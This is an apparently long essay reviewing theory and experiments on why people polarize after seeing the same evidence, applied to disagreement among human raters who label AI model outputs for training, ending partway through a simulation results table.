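According to Benoît and Dubra, bias theories, by contrast, often predict polarization whenever people disagree and the evidence is mixed, whether or not the evidence is familiar. But a researcher has to decide beforehand what counts as unfamiliar. If raters judge both hedges and citations by asking whether the model is putting on a show, the citations aren't unfamiliar in the relevant sense. A researcher who decided this only after seeing the results could make the theory fit any outcome.

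The theory also predicts that people who know the same body of evidence will be especially prone to polarize. Benoît and Dubra give the example of economists who agree that wages move little in a business cycle while employment moves a lot. Some conclude that markets work badly because prices are sticky, and others that markets work well and people readily change how much they work. Another such cycle will strengthen the opinions of many on both sides. Veteran raters who have graded the same batches should therefore split more cleanly than newcomers, the opposite of what we would expect if inexperience caused the disagreement, and their earlier opinions should better predict which way they move.

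When people who have seen different amounts of similar evidence get another piece of the same kind, only those with the strongest opinions are sure to polarize. In rating data, the most trusting and most distrustful raters would become more extreme, while those in between might show no clear pattern. This pattern looks like dogmatism, and a bias theory could predict it too, so finding it wouldn't tell us much about the cause.

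If the theory is right, more evidence on the disputed question is a poor way to reunite a divided group. Benoît and Dubra recommend first giving people information about the ancillary matter. For example, telling raters how often the model's hedged answers have been correct would probably do more to bring them together than showing them another hundred hedged answers.

### When learning that two issues go together drives people apart

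People can also diverge on several questions at once. In the example of economic and immigration policy, the two people did so after learning only that the mixed packages were wrong. Danenberg (2025, last revised March 2026) attributes this to what people learn about how the issues are linked.

The effect doesn't need unusual starting beliefs. Suppose one rater thinks a model has a 0.6 chance of being reliable on medicine and an independent 0.6 chance of being reliable on law. This rater gives a probability of 0.36 to its being reliable on both and 0.16 to its being reliable on neither. A second rater starts at 0.4 on each subject. Both then learn that the model is reliable on both subjects or on neither, but not which. The first rater's probability for each subject rises to 0.36/0.52, or about 0.69, and the second rater's falls to about 0.31.

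Danenberg identifies three conditions that evidence must meet to keep two people disagreeing on both of two issues indefinitely. It must not rule out the most extreme positions on either issue, but it must rule out some combinations that contain them. It must not point clearly to low positions overall or to high ones. And it must not systematically pair a high position on one issue with a low position on the other. When each issue has only two positions, only evidence that the issues go together meets these conditions. With more positions, other evidence can meet them too.

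If we also require two people to diverge on how likely the truth is to be high on both issues at once, a single piece of evidence can still produce this, but an endless series can't. Whether polarization carries over to people's overall positions depends on how they combine their views on the separate issues. Danenberg finds that lasting polarization carries over if they add the issues up. If they multiply them, it carries over only in the short run, and if each issue matters much more when the other is also high, it may not carry over at all. So raters could stay divided if they add marks for accuracy and tone, but might not if they demand both.

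Something similar happens in larger networks of connected beliefs. *Change My View?* (Freeborn, Alikhani and Sicilia, 2026) describes a model by Freeborn in which rational agents split into factions even though they agree on how their beliefs connect and see identical evidence. Their beliefs as a whole become more alike, while their answers to the questions people argue about move further apart.

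### Whether endless evidence brings agreement

All this seems to conflict with the well-known expectation that people who see the same evidence will end up agreeing. Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016), in *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning*, quote a strong version from Leonard Savage, who wrote in 1954 that a Bayesian who gives the truth any nonzero probability will eventually learn it from informative evidence. In 1962 David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved that two people who agree on which events have zero probability will come to make the same predictions about future evidence.

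But people can predict the same evidence and still explain it differently. Suppose A and B, the two raters from the original hedging example, read answers from one model forever, and it hedges 60% of the time. Both will learn this rate, but it is equally likely whether the model is reliable and its hedging signals care, or it is unreliable and its hedging signals ignorance. A initially gave these two combinations probabilities of 0.48 and 0.08, a ratio of six to one, and more answers can't change that ratio. A therefore ends up about 86% sure that the model is reliable, while B, who began with the ratio reversed, ends up about 14% sure.

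Whether endless evidence brings agreement depends on an assumption called identification. It holds when each possible truth would produce a different long-run pattern of evidence, so enough evidence would show which one is correct. The lasting polarization Danenberg describes can occur only if identification fails, meaning that at least one false possibility would produce exactly the same evidence as the truth.

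In Benoît and Dubra's death-penalty example, murder rises in 72%, 80%, 9% or 10% of the places that adopt the penalty, depending on which of four situations is real, so a long record would identify the real one. But at any stage, one more mixed study still pushes the people with the strongest opinions apart, even as a growing share of the population moves in the same direction. Observing a group polarize therefore doesn't show that its members will never agree.

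Acemoglu and colleagues study what happens when people are slightly unsure what the evidence means. Two people watch an endless series of signals, each either a or b. In the standard model, they know how often a appears in each possible state of the world. Acemoglu and colleagues instead assume that they have slight doubts about those frequencies. For any standard model, doubts of some form can be arbitrarily small and still leave both people nearly certain that their beliefs will end up significantly different, with each expecting to learn the truth and the other to miss it.

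Disagreement can persist because a person's long-run belief depends on a ratio: how probable they had thought the observed frequency would be in one state, divided by how probable they had thought it would be in the other. Two people may both have thought that frequency very improbable in one of the states but still disagree about the ratio. In the paper's main example, disagreement survives if the probability people assign to large surprises falls off slowly, as in a Pareto distribution, but not if it falls off quickly, as in a normal distribution. Beliefs can also stay close together for long periods before they separate, so even a long study might report agreement too soon.

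Someone can plausibly doubt whether a signal supports a conclusion or counts against it. Acemoglu and colleagues imagine a university president who is deciding whether to promote a candidate and has heard that a certain journal publishes only exceptional work. Three papers in that journal make a strong case for promotion and five make a stronger one, but two thousand would make her doubt what she had heard about the journal.

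For questions of fact, a company can often tell which of the two explanations of the hedging is right by checking the model's answers against a trusted reference. Collecting more hedged answers would not settle this. If the raters disagree because of their values, there may be nothing to check the answers against.

### When people trust different sources

References only help if raters trust them. In *The role of source reliability in belief polarisation*, Henderson and Gebharter study a simple model in which a source is either reliable and always reports the truth, or unreliable and says "yes" with a fixed probability whether or not the claim is true. At the start, people's trust in a source doesn't depend on what they believe about the claim.

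In this model, a single report can't polarize people on the claim, because a "yes" raises everyone's belief by an amount that depends on how much they trust the source. Two conflicting reports can polarize them. Suppose an unreliable source says "yes" 40% of the time. Alice gives the claim a probability of 0.75, and gives the first source a 0.6 probability of being reliable and the second 0.4. Bob gives the claim 0.25 and has the opposite levels of trust. When the first source says "yes" and the second says "no", Alice's belief rises to about 0.87 and Bob's falls to about 0.20. If they had swapped their initial beliefs in the claim but not their levels of trust, the same two reports would have brought them closer together.

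Different levels of trust can therefore be enough to cause polarization here, but different opinions about the claim are not. Henderson and Gebharter find that polarization occurs in at most a quarter of the possible combinations of trust, and more reports don't raise that limit. Like the figure from Jern and colleagues' random networks, this is a share of mathematical possibilities, so we can infer little from it about how often real people polarize.

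One report can also polarize people about the source. If Alice and Bob hear only the first "yes", both become more confident in the claim. But Alice's trust in that source rises from 0.60 to about 0.74, because it agreed with what she already thought, and Bob's falls from 0.40 to about 0.29. This could help explain how whole groups split. People who believe a claim will tend to gain trust in sources that support it, and later reports from those sources will then move them further. Henderson and Gebharter don't model repeated reports from one source, so they don't show how far this would go. The effect suggests that when raters check answers online, a company should find out which sites each of them relies on before treating their verdicts as independent judgments of the same facts.

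### What raters should do when they learn each other's verdicts

More evidence might resolve a disagreement, and so might discussion. Aumann's *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976) proved that if two people have the same prior, and their posteriors for some event are common knowledge, then those posteriors must be equal, even if the two have seen different information. Something is common knowledge when both people know it, each knows that the other knows it, and so on indefinitely.

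Aumann illustrates the idea with a coin of unknown bias. Two people think every possible bias equally likely, and each sees one toss. One sees heads and gives the next toss a 2/3 chance of heads, while the other sees tails and gives it 1/3. Once they tell each other these numbers, each can work out what the other saw, and both move to 1/2. If neither knows how many tosses the other has seen, each learns less from the other's number. They then revise and announce new numbers, and the theorem implies that they will continue until they agree.

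Two people can know each other's probabilities for a claim and still disagree, as another of Aumann's examples shows. There are four equally likely states, and the claim is true in states 1 and 4. One person learns whether the state is in the pair 1 and 2 or the pair 3 and 4, and the other learns only whether it is state 4. In state 1, the first person gives the claim a probability of 1/2 and the second gives it 1/3, and each can work out the other's number. But the second person can't rule out state 3, where the first would be unsure of the second's number, so the numbers aren't common knowledge. If they announce their numbers in turn, they come to agree. The second person says 1/3, which publicly rules out state 4. In state 3, the first person would now say 0, so when the first says 1/2, the second can rule out state 3 as well and moves to 1/2.

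Raters who see each other's labels learn much less than this. In the medicine example, the pharmacist chose the direct answer and the former moderator chose the guarded one. If the moderator knew that they shared values, the moderator could infer that the pharmacist put the chance of an incompetent asker below one in eight, but not that the figure was 0.05. If their values might differ, the moderator could infer even less, because the pharmacist might care less about the harm. The theorem concerns beliefs about facts, so it gives raters no reason to agree on how much weight to give a poisoning.

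Aumann's theorem also requires equal priors. Aumann cites John Harsanyi's view that people who have always had exactly the same information have no rational basis for different probabilities. If that is right, the pharmacist and the moderator differ only because of what they saw at the counter and on the forum, and each should treat the other's opinion as information about what they haven't seen. Aumann notes that the theorem might count against Harsanyi, because people who respect each other's opinions do disagree about probabilities. They may, however, suspect each other of systematic bias. If two people's priors really differ, Aumann thinks reconciling their probabilities no longer makes sense as an exchange of information. Formal work on AI often takes common priors for granted. *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (2025) finds the assumption implicit in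 cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a model in which a machine learns a person's goals by working with them.

Andreoni and Mylovanov (2012), in *Diverging Opinions*, tested whether people learn from one another as the theorem requires. Participants judged whether two hidden values, each 0 or 1, matched. Each person got a private clue about one value, and everyone then saw public clues about the other. As the public clues accumulated, the judgments of people with different private clues diverged. In the last round, participants saw what the others in their group had chosen throughout, which was enough to work out the missing clues. A sizable minority still disagreed. On average, participants gave their own information more than twice the weight they gave to that of the five others. Much of this extra weight came from people who had made a basic error in the first round. Without them,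 it was about 50% and no longer statistically significant.

In a later experiment with a similar design, reported in *Does Observation of Others' Actions Prevent Polarization?*, Arai, Asako and colleagues (2024) found that showing people the others' choices once didn't stop them from polarizing, but showing them in every round did. Polarization returned when some participants had no private clue, apparently because the informed ones stopped trusting the crowd. Some groups that saw the choices repeatedly agreed on the wrong answer. Arai and colleagues suspect that people treat repeated information as if it were new. A company that repeatedly showed raters the majority verdict might therefore get agreement without pooling what the raters know.

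### Whether people can foresee their own change of mind

Most of these models explain polarization by what people happen to learn. Dorst (2023) argues in *Rational Polarization* that standard Bayesian models can't explain why people can often predict that they will polarize. A standard Bayesian's current belief must equal the average of their possible later beliefs, weighted by probability, a rule philosophers call Reflection. Rater A follows this rule. Before reading an answer, A assigns a probability of 0.424 to it being hedged, which would move A to 0.736, and 0.576 to it being plain, which would move A to 0.50. The weighted average is 0.60, A's starting belief. An outsider who knows that the next answer is hedged can predict that A and B will move apart, but A and B can't.

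Yet people often predict which way their own opinions will go. In 1961 the philosopher G. A. Cohen was choosing between Harvard and Oxford for graduate school. He had no view on whether philosophers can separate truths of meaning from truths of fact. Most students at Oxford accepted the distinction and most at Harvard rejected it, so Cohen could foresee accepting it if he went to Oxford and rejecting it if he went to Harvard. But his choice of university was no evidence about whether the distinction was sound.

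The objection also limits what Danenberg's result can explain. In one of Dorst's examples, Nathan is undecided about abortion and about guns and sees no connection between them. He knows that people who take up politics usually come to accept both conservative positions or reject both. He can therefore expect to become more confident that the two positions are either both right or both wrong, which violates Reflection. Evidence that issues are connected can polarize standard Bayesians only if they couldn't have expected that evidence.

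Dorst proposes instead that evidence can be ambiguous, meaning that a rational person may be unsure how to respond to it. In one example, Haley has seven seconds to decide whether a string such as P_A_ET can be completed to make a word. A fair coin toss determined whether she got a completable string, so she starts with a probability of 1/2 that there is a word. If there is one, she has an even chance of finding it. If she finds "planet", she becomes certain. If she finds nothing, standard Bayesian updating would lower her probability to 1/3. Her average later probability would then be 1/4 × 1 + 3/4 × 1/3 = 1/2, as Reflection requires.

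Dorst thinks she should also respond to whether the string looks like a word, even though she can't always tell. In Dorst's model, her rational confidence that there is a word is 2/3 if she has missed one and 1/3 if there is none. The average is now 1/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 2/3 + 1/2 × 1/3, or about 0.58. She can expect to become more confident that there is a word, and more accurate. Over many such searches, she can predict that she will become confident that more than half of the strings have completions, although she now expects only half to. Dorst proves that ambiguity of this kind is necessary and sufficient for predictable polarization to be rational, provided that rational changes of belief are those that respect the value of evidence.

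Finding a flaw in an argument is clear evidence against it, but failing to find one can leave a person unsure whether they missed something, as in a word search. People who look for flaws in different places will therefore move towards different opinions. In MIT's *How do reasonable people disagree?*, Dorst describes them as "selectively scrutinizing information". A rater who looks for a model's mistakes may likewise expect to end up with a lower opinion of it than a colleague who looks for its strengths.

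A blog post, *Contra Kevin Dorst's Rational Polarization*, replies that the ambiguity disappears once Haley has a complete set of prior beliefs. She needs a probability for every combination of what is true and what she might observe, including any vague sense that a string looks like a word. She can then update on what she observes, and Reflection holds. In Dorst's model, a string looks like a word exactly when there is one, so the post objects that looking like a word is not a separate observation. It accepts that real people can't track so many probabilities and may drift predictably as a result, but it counts the drift as irrational.

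A commenter on the post turns this into a bet. Suppose Haley expects her later belief in heads to average 0.52. The commenter buys a ticket from her for $0.50 that pays $1 on heads. The commenter also pays her $0.48, her expected later price, for the right to receive a ticket after the search that pays $1 on tails. The two tickets cost $0.98 and together always pay $1, so Haley is sure to lose $0.02. Dorst maintains that nobody can use such changes of belief to guarantee a loss, so Haley would have to refuse the second sale at that price. Someone replying asks why anyone would turn down $0.49 now for something they expect to be worth less than that to them right afterwards.

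The critic seems right about an ideal reasoner who can always say what they have observed. It is harder to say whether that standard suits someone with seven seconds and a vague hunch, and both sides expect real people to drift. With ratings, foreseeable drift is hard to tell from ordinary drift in practice. If a company's error hunters gradually lower their scores, they may have found more errors than they expected. To show that Reflection had failed, the company would have to ask them, before they started, where they expected their opinion of the model to end up.

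## Laboratory studies of people who read the same evidence and move apart

Theory shows that sensible people can move apart after reading the same evidence. Experiments are needed to show whether people actually do, and whether good reasoning is the cause. Most of this work goes back to one study of opinions about the death penalty. Ross and Anderson were discussing that study when they called polarization irrational.

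### Two invented studies of the death penalty

Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979), in *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization*, surveyed 151 Stanford undergraduates and chose 48 with firm, consistent views on the death penalty, 24 in favour and 24 against. They gave these students two invented studies, one concluding that the penalty deters murder and the other that it doesn't. One study compared murder rates before and after states adopted the penalty, and the other compared neighbouring states with and without it. The researchers varied which method supported which conclusion and which study came first.

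For each study, students first saw a card with only the result and rated, from −8 to 8, how far the result had changed their attitude to the death penalty and their belief in its deterrent effect. They then read about the method and critics' objections to it, and rated the study's quality and how convincing it was. After writing a short explanation, they rated the changes in their views again. *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?* (Guess and Coppock, 2020) reprints the average ratings alongside those from its own replication.

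| Average rating | Supporters | Opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the pro-deterrence study | 1.5 | −2.1 |
| Quality of the anti-deterrence study | −1.6 | −0.3 |
| How convincing the pro-deterrence study was | 1.4 | −2.1 |
| How convincing the anti-deterrence study was | −1.8 | 0.1 |
| Reported change in support for the death penalty | +1.5 | −1.7 |
| Reported change in belief that it deters | +1.4 | −1.8 |

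Each group rated the study that agreed with it as higher quality, by 3.1 points among supporters and 1.8 among opponents. A general dislike of one method can't explain this, because each method supported one conclusion for some students and the opposite conclusion for others. After reading one study for their side and one against it, both groups said they had become more certain of their views.

The students' first reactions were less divided. After seeing only the result of the pro-deterrence study, supporters reported that their belief in deterrence had risen by 1.9 points, and opponents reported a rise of 0.7. After seeing the opposite result, supporters reported a drop of 0.9 and opponents a drop of 1.6. Both groups shifted in the direction of each result, but they shifted further when it agreed with their own view. This left each group with a small net shift toward its own side, which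 grew after the students read the studies' methods and criticisms of them.

### Judging a study and learning from it

Lord and colleagues defended the higher marks the students gave to studies that fit their views, but not the students' growing confidence. They wrote that there can be "no real quarrel" with thinking a study sounder because it fits what one's theory predicts. For example, someone who reads about a herbal cure for cancer may well doubt the report before doubting everything else they know about cancer. The students' "sin", they argued, was then using evidence they had already judged in the light of a theory to strengthen that same theory.

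Suppose, as a simple case, that a student is 80% sure that the death penalty deters murder, and that any study of the question reaches the true answer 70% of the time. If the student reads one study for deterrence and one against, the first multiplies the odds of deterrence by 7/3 and the second by 3/7, so the student should still be 80% sure. But one of the studies must be wrong, and the student should be 80% sure that it is the one against deterrence. The student can therefore reasonably rate that study much lower, but becoming any surer about the death penalty would count the original 80% twice.

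Jern and colleagues reply that the students may not have been in the simple case. Suppose a student is 80% sure that the penalty deters, but thinks most experts disagree and suspects researchers of finding what they expect to find. Contradictory results are more likely if the experts are wrong, because the truth then favors one result and the researchers' expectations favor the other. With the probabilities in one of Jern and colleagues' networks, the student's confidence should rise from 80% to about 88%, and an opponent with mirror-image beliefs should move just as far the other way. Both would be following Bayes' rule in doing what Lord and colleagues called a sin.

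The reply is logically sound, but it can't show how the students reasoned, and Jern and colleagues don't claim that it does. Nobody asked the students what they thought of criminologists. When supporters read the anti-deterrence study second, they became slightly surer that the penalty deters, which the model doesn't predict. Lord and colleagues didn't report how much individual answers varied, so this may have been chance. Jern and colleagues also accept that a student who dismissed the unwelcome study entirely, instead of giving it a small chance of being right, would have ended up too confident.

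### A cover-up and a false alarm

In two other well-known experiments, people moved apart after reading a single text. In one, Batson (1975) gave people with strong or weak Christian beliefs a story in which church leaders hid new evidence that Jesus was not the son of God. The less religious readers became less certain of their beliefs, and the more religious ones became more certain. Batson thought the believers might have overcompensated for a threat. Jern and colleagues suggest instead that believers expect the world to challenge a true faith, so the challenge was roughly what they would have predicted. This is possible, but believers seem less likely to expect evidence against their faith than ordinary hostility toward Christians.

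Plous (1991) used a real incident in which a false alarm put American nuclear forces on a higher state of readiness for three minutes, until officials recognised the mistake. Both people who thought nuclear deterrence made the country safer and people who thought the opposite became more convinced of their view. The Bayesian case is much stronger here, because the incident showed both a failure and a safeguard that worked. Benoît and Dubra also point out that most participants had already heard of the incident, so it may have helped to form their views before the study. In their written comments, supporters tended to discuss the safeguards and opponents the breakdown. We would expect such comments if the two sides had different background beliefs, but also if each side had looked for reassurance.

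### A diagnosis task with known priors

Participants bring unknown beliefs to a topic like nuclear war, so Jern and colleagues invented a medical scenario in which they could supply the beliefs themselves. They told 417 people recruited online that a patient had one of four made-up diseases, two in each of two classes, and asked which class the patient's disease was in. A chart showed how common each disease had been among earlier patients with the same symptoms.

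The paper's illustrative numbers show why the prediction isn't obvious. In the example, diseases A1, A2, B1 and B2 account for 5%, 30%, 40% and 25% of earlier patients, so the probability of class B starts at 65%. A test names the true disease 70% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. One test points to A1 and another to B1. As with the two election polls, the less likely result is probably the faulty one. Here that is A1, which was rarer among earlier patients, so Bayes' rule raises the probability of class B to about 82%. Someone who had seen a chart with the A and B shares swapped would start at 65% for class A and also rise to about 82%, so the same two results would move these two people further apart. If the tests had instead pointed to A2 and B2, both people would have dropped to 50% for the class they initially favored.

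The experiment used a more lopsided chart to make the effect as large as possible. The test results should have made people surer of the class they already favoured in the polarization condition, and less sure in the moderation condition. In the control condition, the tests named only the two classes and should have changed nothing. The researchers reminded some participants that the tests couldn't both be accurate and made them choose the likelier one. Of the participants given this prompt, 43% became surer in the polarization condition, compared with 22% in the control condition. Of those not given it, 20% became surer in the control condition, and the share was again significantly higher in the polarization condition.

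So the priors made a difference in the predicted direction, but many people did not follow the Bayesian prediction. In the polarization condition, more than half failed to become surer even with the prompt. Without it, the most common response, at 40%, was to become less sure. People did better when the right response was to lose confidence, which 63% did in the moderation condition with the prompt and 52% did without it. Many participants seem to have treated any contradiction as a reason for doubt.

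Gelpí and colleagues repeated the experiment with 314 people and got a similar split, with 44.8% becoming surer in the polarization condition and 30.5% in the control. But the average change in certainty was almost the same in those two conditions, while people in the moderation condition lost a lot of confidence. In the model that best fitted the answers, a person can keep only two possibilities in mind at a time. In this task, such a person tends to polarize less than a perfect reasoner, because the argument for becoming surer depends on keeping track of all four diseases.

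### Reported change and measured change

Lord and colleagues asked students how much their views had changed, rather than asking for their views before and after and comparing the two. This choice turned out to matter a great deal.

Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) again found, in four studies, that people rated essays much higher when the essays agreed with them. People who favored such essays more strongly also reported more change in their attitudes, and on capital punishment the reported changes polarized. Guess and Coppock count this team among five that repeated the original experiment and compared attitudes measured before and after, and none of the five found polarization with that comparison.

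Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, separated two changes that researchers had been counting together. They regard a move from a moderate position to an extreme one as genuine polarization, but prefer to call a move from neutral to moderate "articulating a position". They concluded that genuine polarization was "real but infrequent". Their data also suggested that thinking about the issue changed people's attitudes, and that the new evidence added little. If so, an experiment that gives everyone the same mixed evidence can't show the effect of that evidence, because it has no group that only thought about the issue.

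Guess and Coppock compared the two measures. In 2014 they gave 118 people online the original materials, lightly updated. Quality ratings split almost exactly as they had at Stanford, by 3.2 points among supporters and 2.8 among opponents. The reported changes were larger than the original ones, with supporters saying they had moved 2.6 points toward the death penalty and opponents 3.1 points away from it. But these people were part of a larger experiment, which also recorded their attitudes before and after and randomly assigned others to different pairs of studies. The two studies in a pair could both favour deterrence, both count against it, both be inconclusive, or be a mix of these.

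With random assignment, supporters and opponents changed their beliefs in the same direction and by similar amounts. Reading two pro-deterrence studies instead of two anti-deterrence ones raised belief in deterrence by about one point on a seven-point scale in both groups. Reading one of each, as in the experiment by Lord and colleagues, raised it by about 0.3 points in each group compared with reading two inconclusive studies, although the estimate was statistically significant only among opponents. The original theory predicted that the mixed pair would lower opponents' belief in deterrence.

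It is less clear why people report changes that before-and-after measurements don't show. People have to remember how they felt earlier to say how much they have changed, and someone who has just spent several minutes finding fault with the other side's study may feel surer without holding a different opinion. The scale could also account for part of the gap. A person who has already chosen the most extreme answer can't choose a more extreme one later, but can still report feeling more strongly. These experiments recruit the people most likely to be near the ends of a scale, so before-and-after measurements may miss some real strengthening of opinion. However, the limits of the scale can't explain why opponents moved the wrong way.

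Guess and Coppock ran two more experiments on other topics. In one, 2,122 people in a nationally representative American sample saw invented evidence about gun laws within weeks of the 2016 mass shooting in Orlando. The evidence changed most opinions very little. Its clearest effect was among people who had favoured stricter laws, the group in which evidence against gun control would be expected to cause a backlash. That evidence instead lowered their support by about seven percentage points. In the other experiment, people watched two videos about the minimum wage. Compared with seeing one video on each side, seeing two in favour raised the wage that opponents wanted by about $0.60 and the wage that supporters wanted by about $1.40. Seeing two against lowered those wages by about $0.70 and $1.70 respectively.

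Over the three experiments, 23 of 24 estimated effects went in the direction of the information. An *Errata* notice later corrected several participant counts and estimates without changing this conclusion. Guess and Coppock stress that the result concerns averages, so some individuals may have moved the other way. In the minimum-wage experiment, preferred wages varied more among people who saw one particular pair of opposed videos than among those who saw neutral ones. That could mean that a few people hardened their views, or only that some moved further than others in the same direction.

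Other large experiments have mostly had similar results. Coppock (2016), *Positive, Small, Homogeneous, and Durable*, drew on 20 survey experiments, and its title describes the effects of information on people's political views. Guess and Coppock also cite Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter, who tested 36 corrections of political falsehoods and found only one that strengthened the false belief. One objection is that most of these messages didn't touch anything the participants cared deeply about. *Confronting Core Issues* addresses this with an experiment using the language model GPT-3 to write arguments against each participant's most deeply held position. It reports credible evidence of polarization, but only when the arguments were "contentious and vitriolic".

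Parallel movement is consistent with the Bayesian theory, since most messages in these experiments plainly supported one side, and such evidence should move everyone the same way. It is evidence against the idea that people routinely polarize, whether rationally or not. The earlier finding about quality ratings has held up much better. It appeared at Stanford, in Miller and colleagues' experiments and in the 2014 replication, and its size was about the same wherever Guess and Coppock could compare it.

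### Telling wishes from beliefs

Someone who marks down an unwelcome study may be following their prior beliefs or engaging in motivated reasoning, which means bending an inference toward a conclusion they want to be true. The two are hard to separate because people tend to believe what they want to be true. In *At Least Bias is Bipartisan*, Ditto and colleagues (2018) combined many experiments on how people judge political information and found that people favour their own side, with a correlation of about 0.25 that was nearly the same for liberals (0.235) and conservatives (0.255). But people with different prior beliefs could produce this pattern even if they didn't care which conclusion was true. In *The evidence for motivated reasoning in climate change preference formation*, Druckman and McGrath (2019) make a similar argument about climate change. They think the evidence fits motivated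 reasoning and the alternative equally well, the alternative being that people want to be accurate but disagree about which sources are credible.

Thaler (2024), in *The Fake News Effect*, removed prior beliefs from the problem. Participants answered factual questions, such as what the American murder rate was at the end of Barack Obama's presidency, with a number they thought was equally likely to be too high or too low. A message then told them that the true answer was higher or lower than their guess. The message came either from a source that always told the truth or from one that always lied, and participants had to say how likely it was that the source was the truthful one.

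A Bayesian learns nothing about the source from this message. They think there is a 50% chance that the answer is higher, so they would expect both a truthful source and a lying one to say "higher" half the time. The likelihood ratio is 1, whatever the person believes about crime. If Republicans trust "higher" more and Democrats trust "lower" more, their prior beliefs about the murder rate can't explain the difference.

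Thaler found that 897 people who preferred one party to the other trusted a message more when it suited their party, by 9 percentage points (roughly 62% against 53%). The effect was significant on eight of nine political topics and larger among strong partisans. On neutral questions, such as the latitude of the centre of the United States, trust fell in between. A replication a year later gave the same result. The messages also polarized people on the questions themselves, even though the messages contained no usable information. When people revised their guesses, they were more likely to follow a message that moved them away from the group's average than one that moved them toward it.

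The design depends on people reporting their true midpoint. If they guess hastily, then think harder when they see the message and move toward their party's usual view, they would produce the same pattern even if they judged the message without bias. Thaler tested several versions of this explanation and found little support for them, but can't rule out every one. This is still the best evidence that wishes affect how people judge sources. It is also evidence that the effect is moderate, since a pure partisan would have trusted all of the welcome messages and none of the unwelcome ones.

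Gelpí and colleagues looked for the same effect in the diagnosis task and didn't find it. In a second experiment, 1,206 people diagnosed a problem in their home state, such as a lake turning acidic through either human activity or natural geology. For half of the participants, one of the two explanations would have meant a 5% increase in their taxes. These participants felt more affected by the problem, but the cost made no detectable difference to how they responded to the test results. This finding can easily be reconciled with Thaler's, because an imaginary tax bill is a weaker motive than party loyalty, and because Thaler's messages gave people nothing to judge by except that loyalty, whereas the test results here were informative.

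The newest experiments come closer to what raters do. In *Of preferences and priors*, Celniker and Ditto (2024) asked 4,010 people over four experiments to judge the quality of politically relevant research. Some judged it before they knew the result and others afterwards, so the first group's ratings served as an unbiased standard for the second group's. Among people who knew the result, preferences and prior beliefs each affected the ratings independently. Celniker and Ditto count both effects as bias. By the standard Lord and colleagues accepted, the influence of prior beliefs could be reasonable, but the influence of preferences is hard to defend. *Sorting Fact from Fiction* (2026) reports that motivated reasoning is stronger on complex topics than on simple ones. People with higher cognitive ability were better overall at telling true news from false, but on some topics their ability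 made motivated judgments more common.

### From political claims to model answers

Like the Stanford students, raters regularly mark the quality of a text whose conclusion they already have an opinion about. We should therefore expect a rater who thinks rent control reduces the supply of housing to give a higher mark to an answer that agrees, even when the reasoning on the other side is just as good. We can't tell from the mark whether the rater relied on sound knowledge of housing or on loyalty. To measure the effect, a company could copy these designs by giving raters pairs of answers with matched reasoning and opposite conclusions, or by having some raters judge the reasoning before they see the conclusion. The second method is practical for a long research report, but it would be nearly impossible to use on a three-line reply.

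Assuming that an answer will drive raters apart is much less safe. Most of these experiments recruited people for their strong opinions on a public controversy and measured how their beliefs changed. Raters mostly judge code, recipes and emails, and they compare two answers instead of weighing evidence for a claim. The diagnosis task is probably the closest match emotionally, since people have no feelings about an invented disease. In that task, background beliefs changed the direction in which some people moved, but on average people became hardly any surer than in the control condition. My best guess is that when two raters disagree about an ordinary answer, they usually differed before they read it.

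## Experiments that change what raters believe before they judge

If raters' background hypotheses affect their verdicts, changing a hypothesis should change the verdict. Researchers can test this by randomly assigning raters to groups, giving each group different information, and asking everyone to judge the same outputs. Random assignment makes the groups' values similar on average, so a clear difference in their verdicts should come from the information.

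Some researchers have changed what raters believe about a model's abilities, and others have changed what raters know about the person asking. A third group let raters explain their reasons to one another, which could change almost any belief.

### Judging a move by what the agent will do next

Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, study raters' beliefs about an agent's ability. Their raters compare short clips of the agent's behaviour instead of written answers. In one example, a car can take a short road along a cliff or a longer road away from it. A clip of the cliff road shows a quick trip with no accident. Two raters who want the same things from a car can still disagree about which road is better, because one who expects the trained car to drive perfectly should prefer the cliff clip, while one who expects it to swerve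 now and then should prefer the longer road.

The usual models of raters' choices leave this out. The most common one adds up the rewards within each clip and ignores what might happen afterwards. Another, the regret model, compares each move with the best possible one, which assumes that the agent will act perfectly from then on. Dandekar and colleagues replace perfect behaviour with whatever behaviour the rater expects. Let Q(s, a) be the total reward the rater expects if the agent makes move a in situation s and then carries on as the rater imagines. Let V(s) be the total the rater expects from that situation before knowing the move. The difference, Q(s, a) − V(s), is the move's advantage. The probability that the rater prefers clip X to clip Y is then

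P(X preferred to Y) = e^(αA_X) / (e^(αA_X) + e^(αA_Y)),

where A_X and A_Y are the summed advantages of the moves in each clip, with later moves discounted, and α measures how consistently the rater follows them. This is the Bradley–Terry formula with a score that depends on the rater's beliefs as well as their values.

Suppose a safe move earns nothing, and a risky move leads to a point where the agent either wins or loses the same fixed amount. A rater who thinks the agent will win 60% of the time should prefer the risky move, and a rater who thinks it will win 40% of the time should prefer the safe one. If the agent will actually win 40% of the time, training on the first rater's label teaches the agent to take a gamble that loses on average.

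Dandekar and colleagues put a limit on the damage from such mistakes. They compare a rater's belief with an ideal belief, meaning one that leads to the labels that produce the best agent training can achieve. If the rater misjudges the value of one move in one situation by δ, then

J_rater ≥ J_ideal − δ / (1 − γ).

J is the trained agent's expected total reward, and γ is the discount factor, a number below 1 that sets the weight given to later rewards. In each situation, the agent picks the move that the rater values most. An error of δ can make a worse move rank first only if the better move was ahead by at most δ, so the agent loses at most δ each time it reaches that situation. The discounted number of visits can't exceed 1/(1 − γ), so with γ at 0.9, a one-point misjudgement lowers J by at most ten points.

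The proof depends on strong assumptions. It assumes that raters compare single moves and never choose at random, and that training produces an agent that obeys every label and always makes the same move in the same situation. It also assumes that the agent stores its choice for each situation separately, so an error about one can't affect another. A language model's choices all depend on shared parameters, and Dandekar and colleagues acknowledge that the proof doesn't apply directly to such systems.

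### When accurate beliefs didn't help

To test a less tidy case, they simulated an agent on a seven-by-seven grid, with a reward of 200 for reaching the goal and a penalty of 200 for falling off a cliff. The agent sometimes moved at random, and simulated raters assumed a particular rate of random moves when they labelled its behaviour. The table gives the trained agent's average return.

| Rate the rater assumed | True rate 0 | True rate 0.1 | True rate 0.3 | True rate 0.5 |
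|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.92 | 3.11 | −4.07 | −8.45 |
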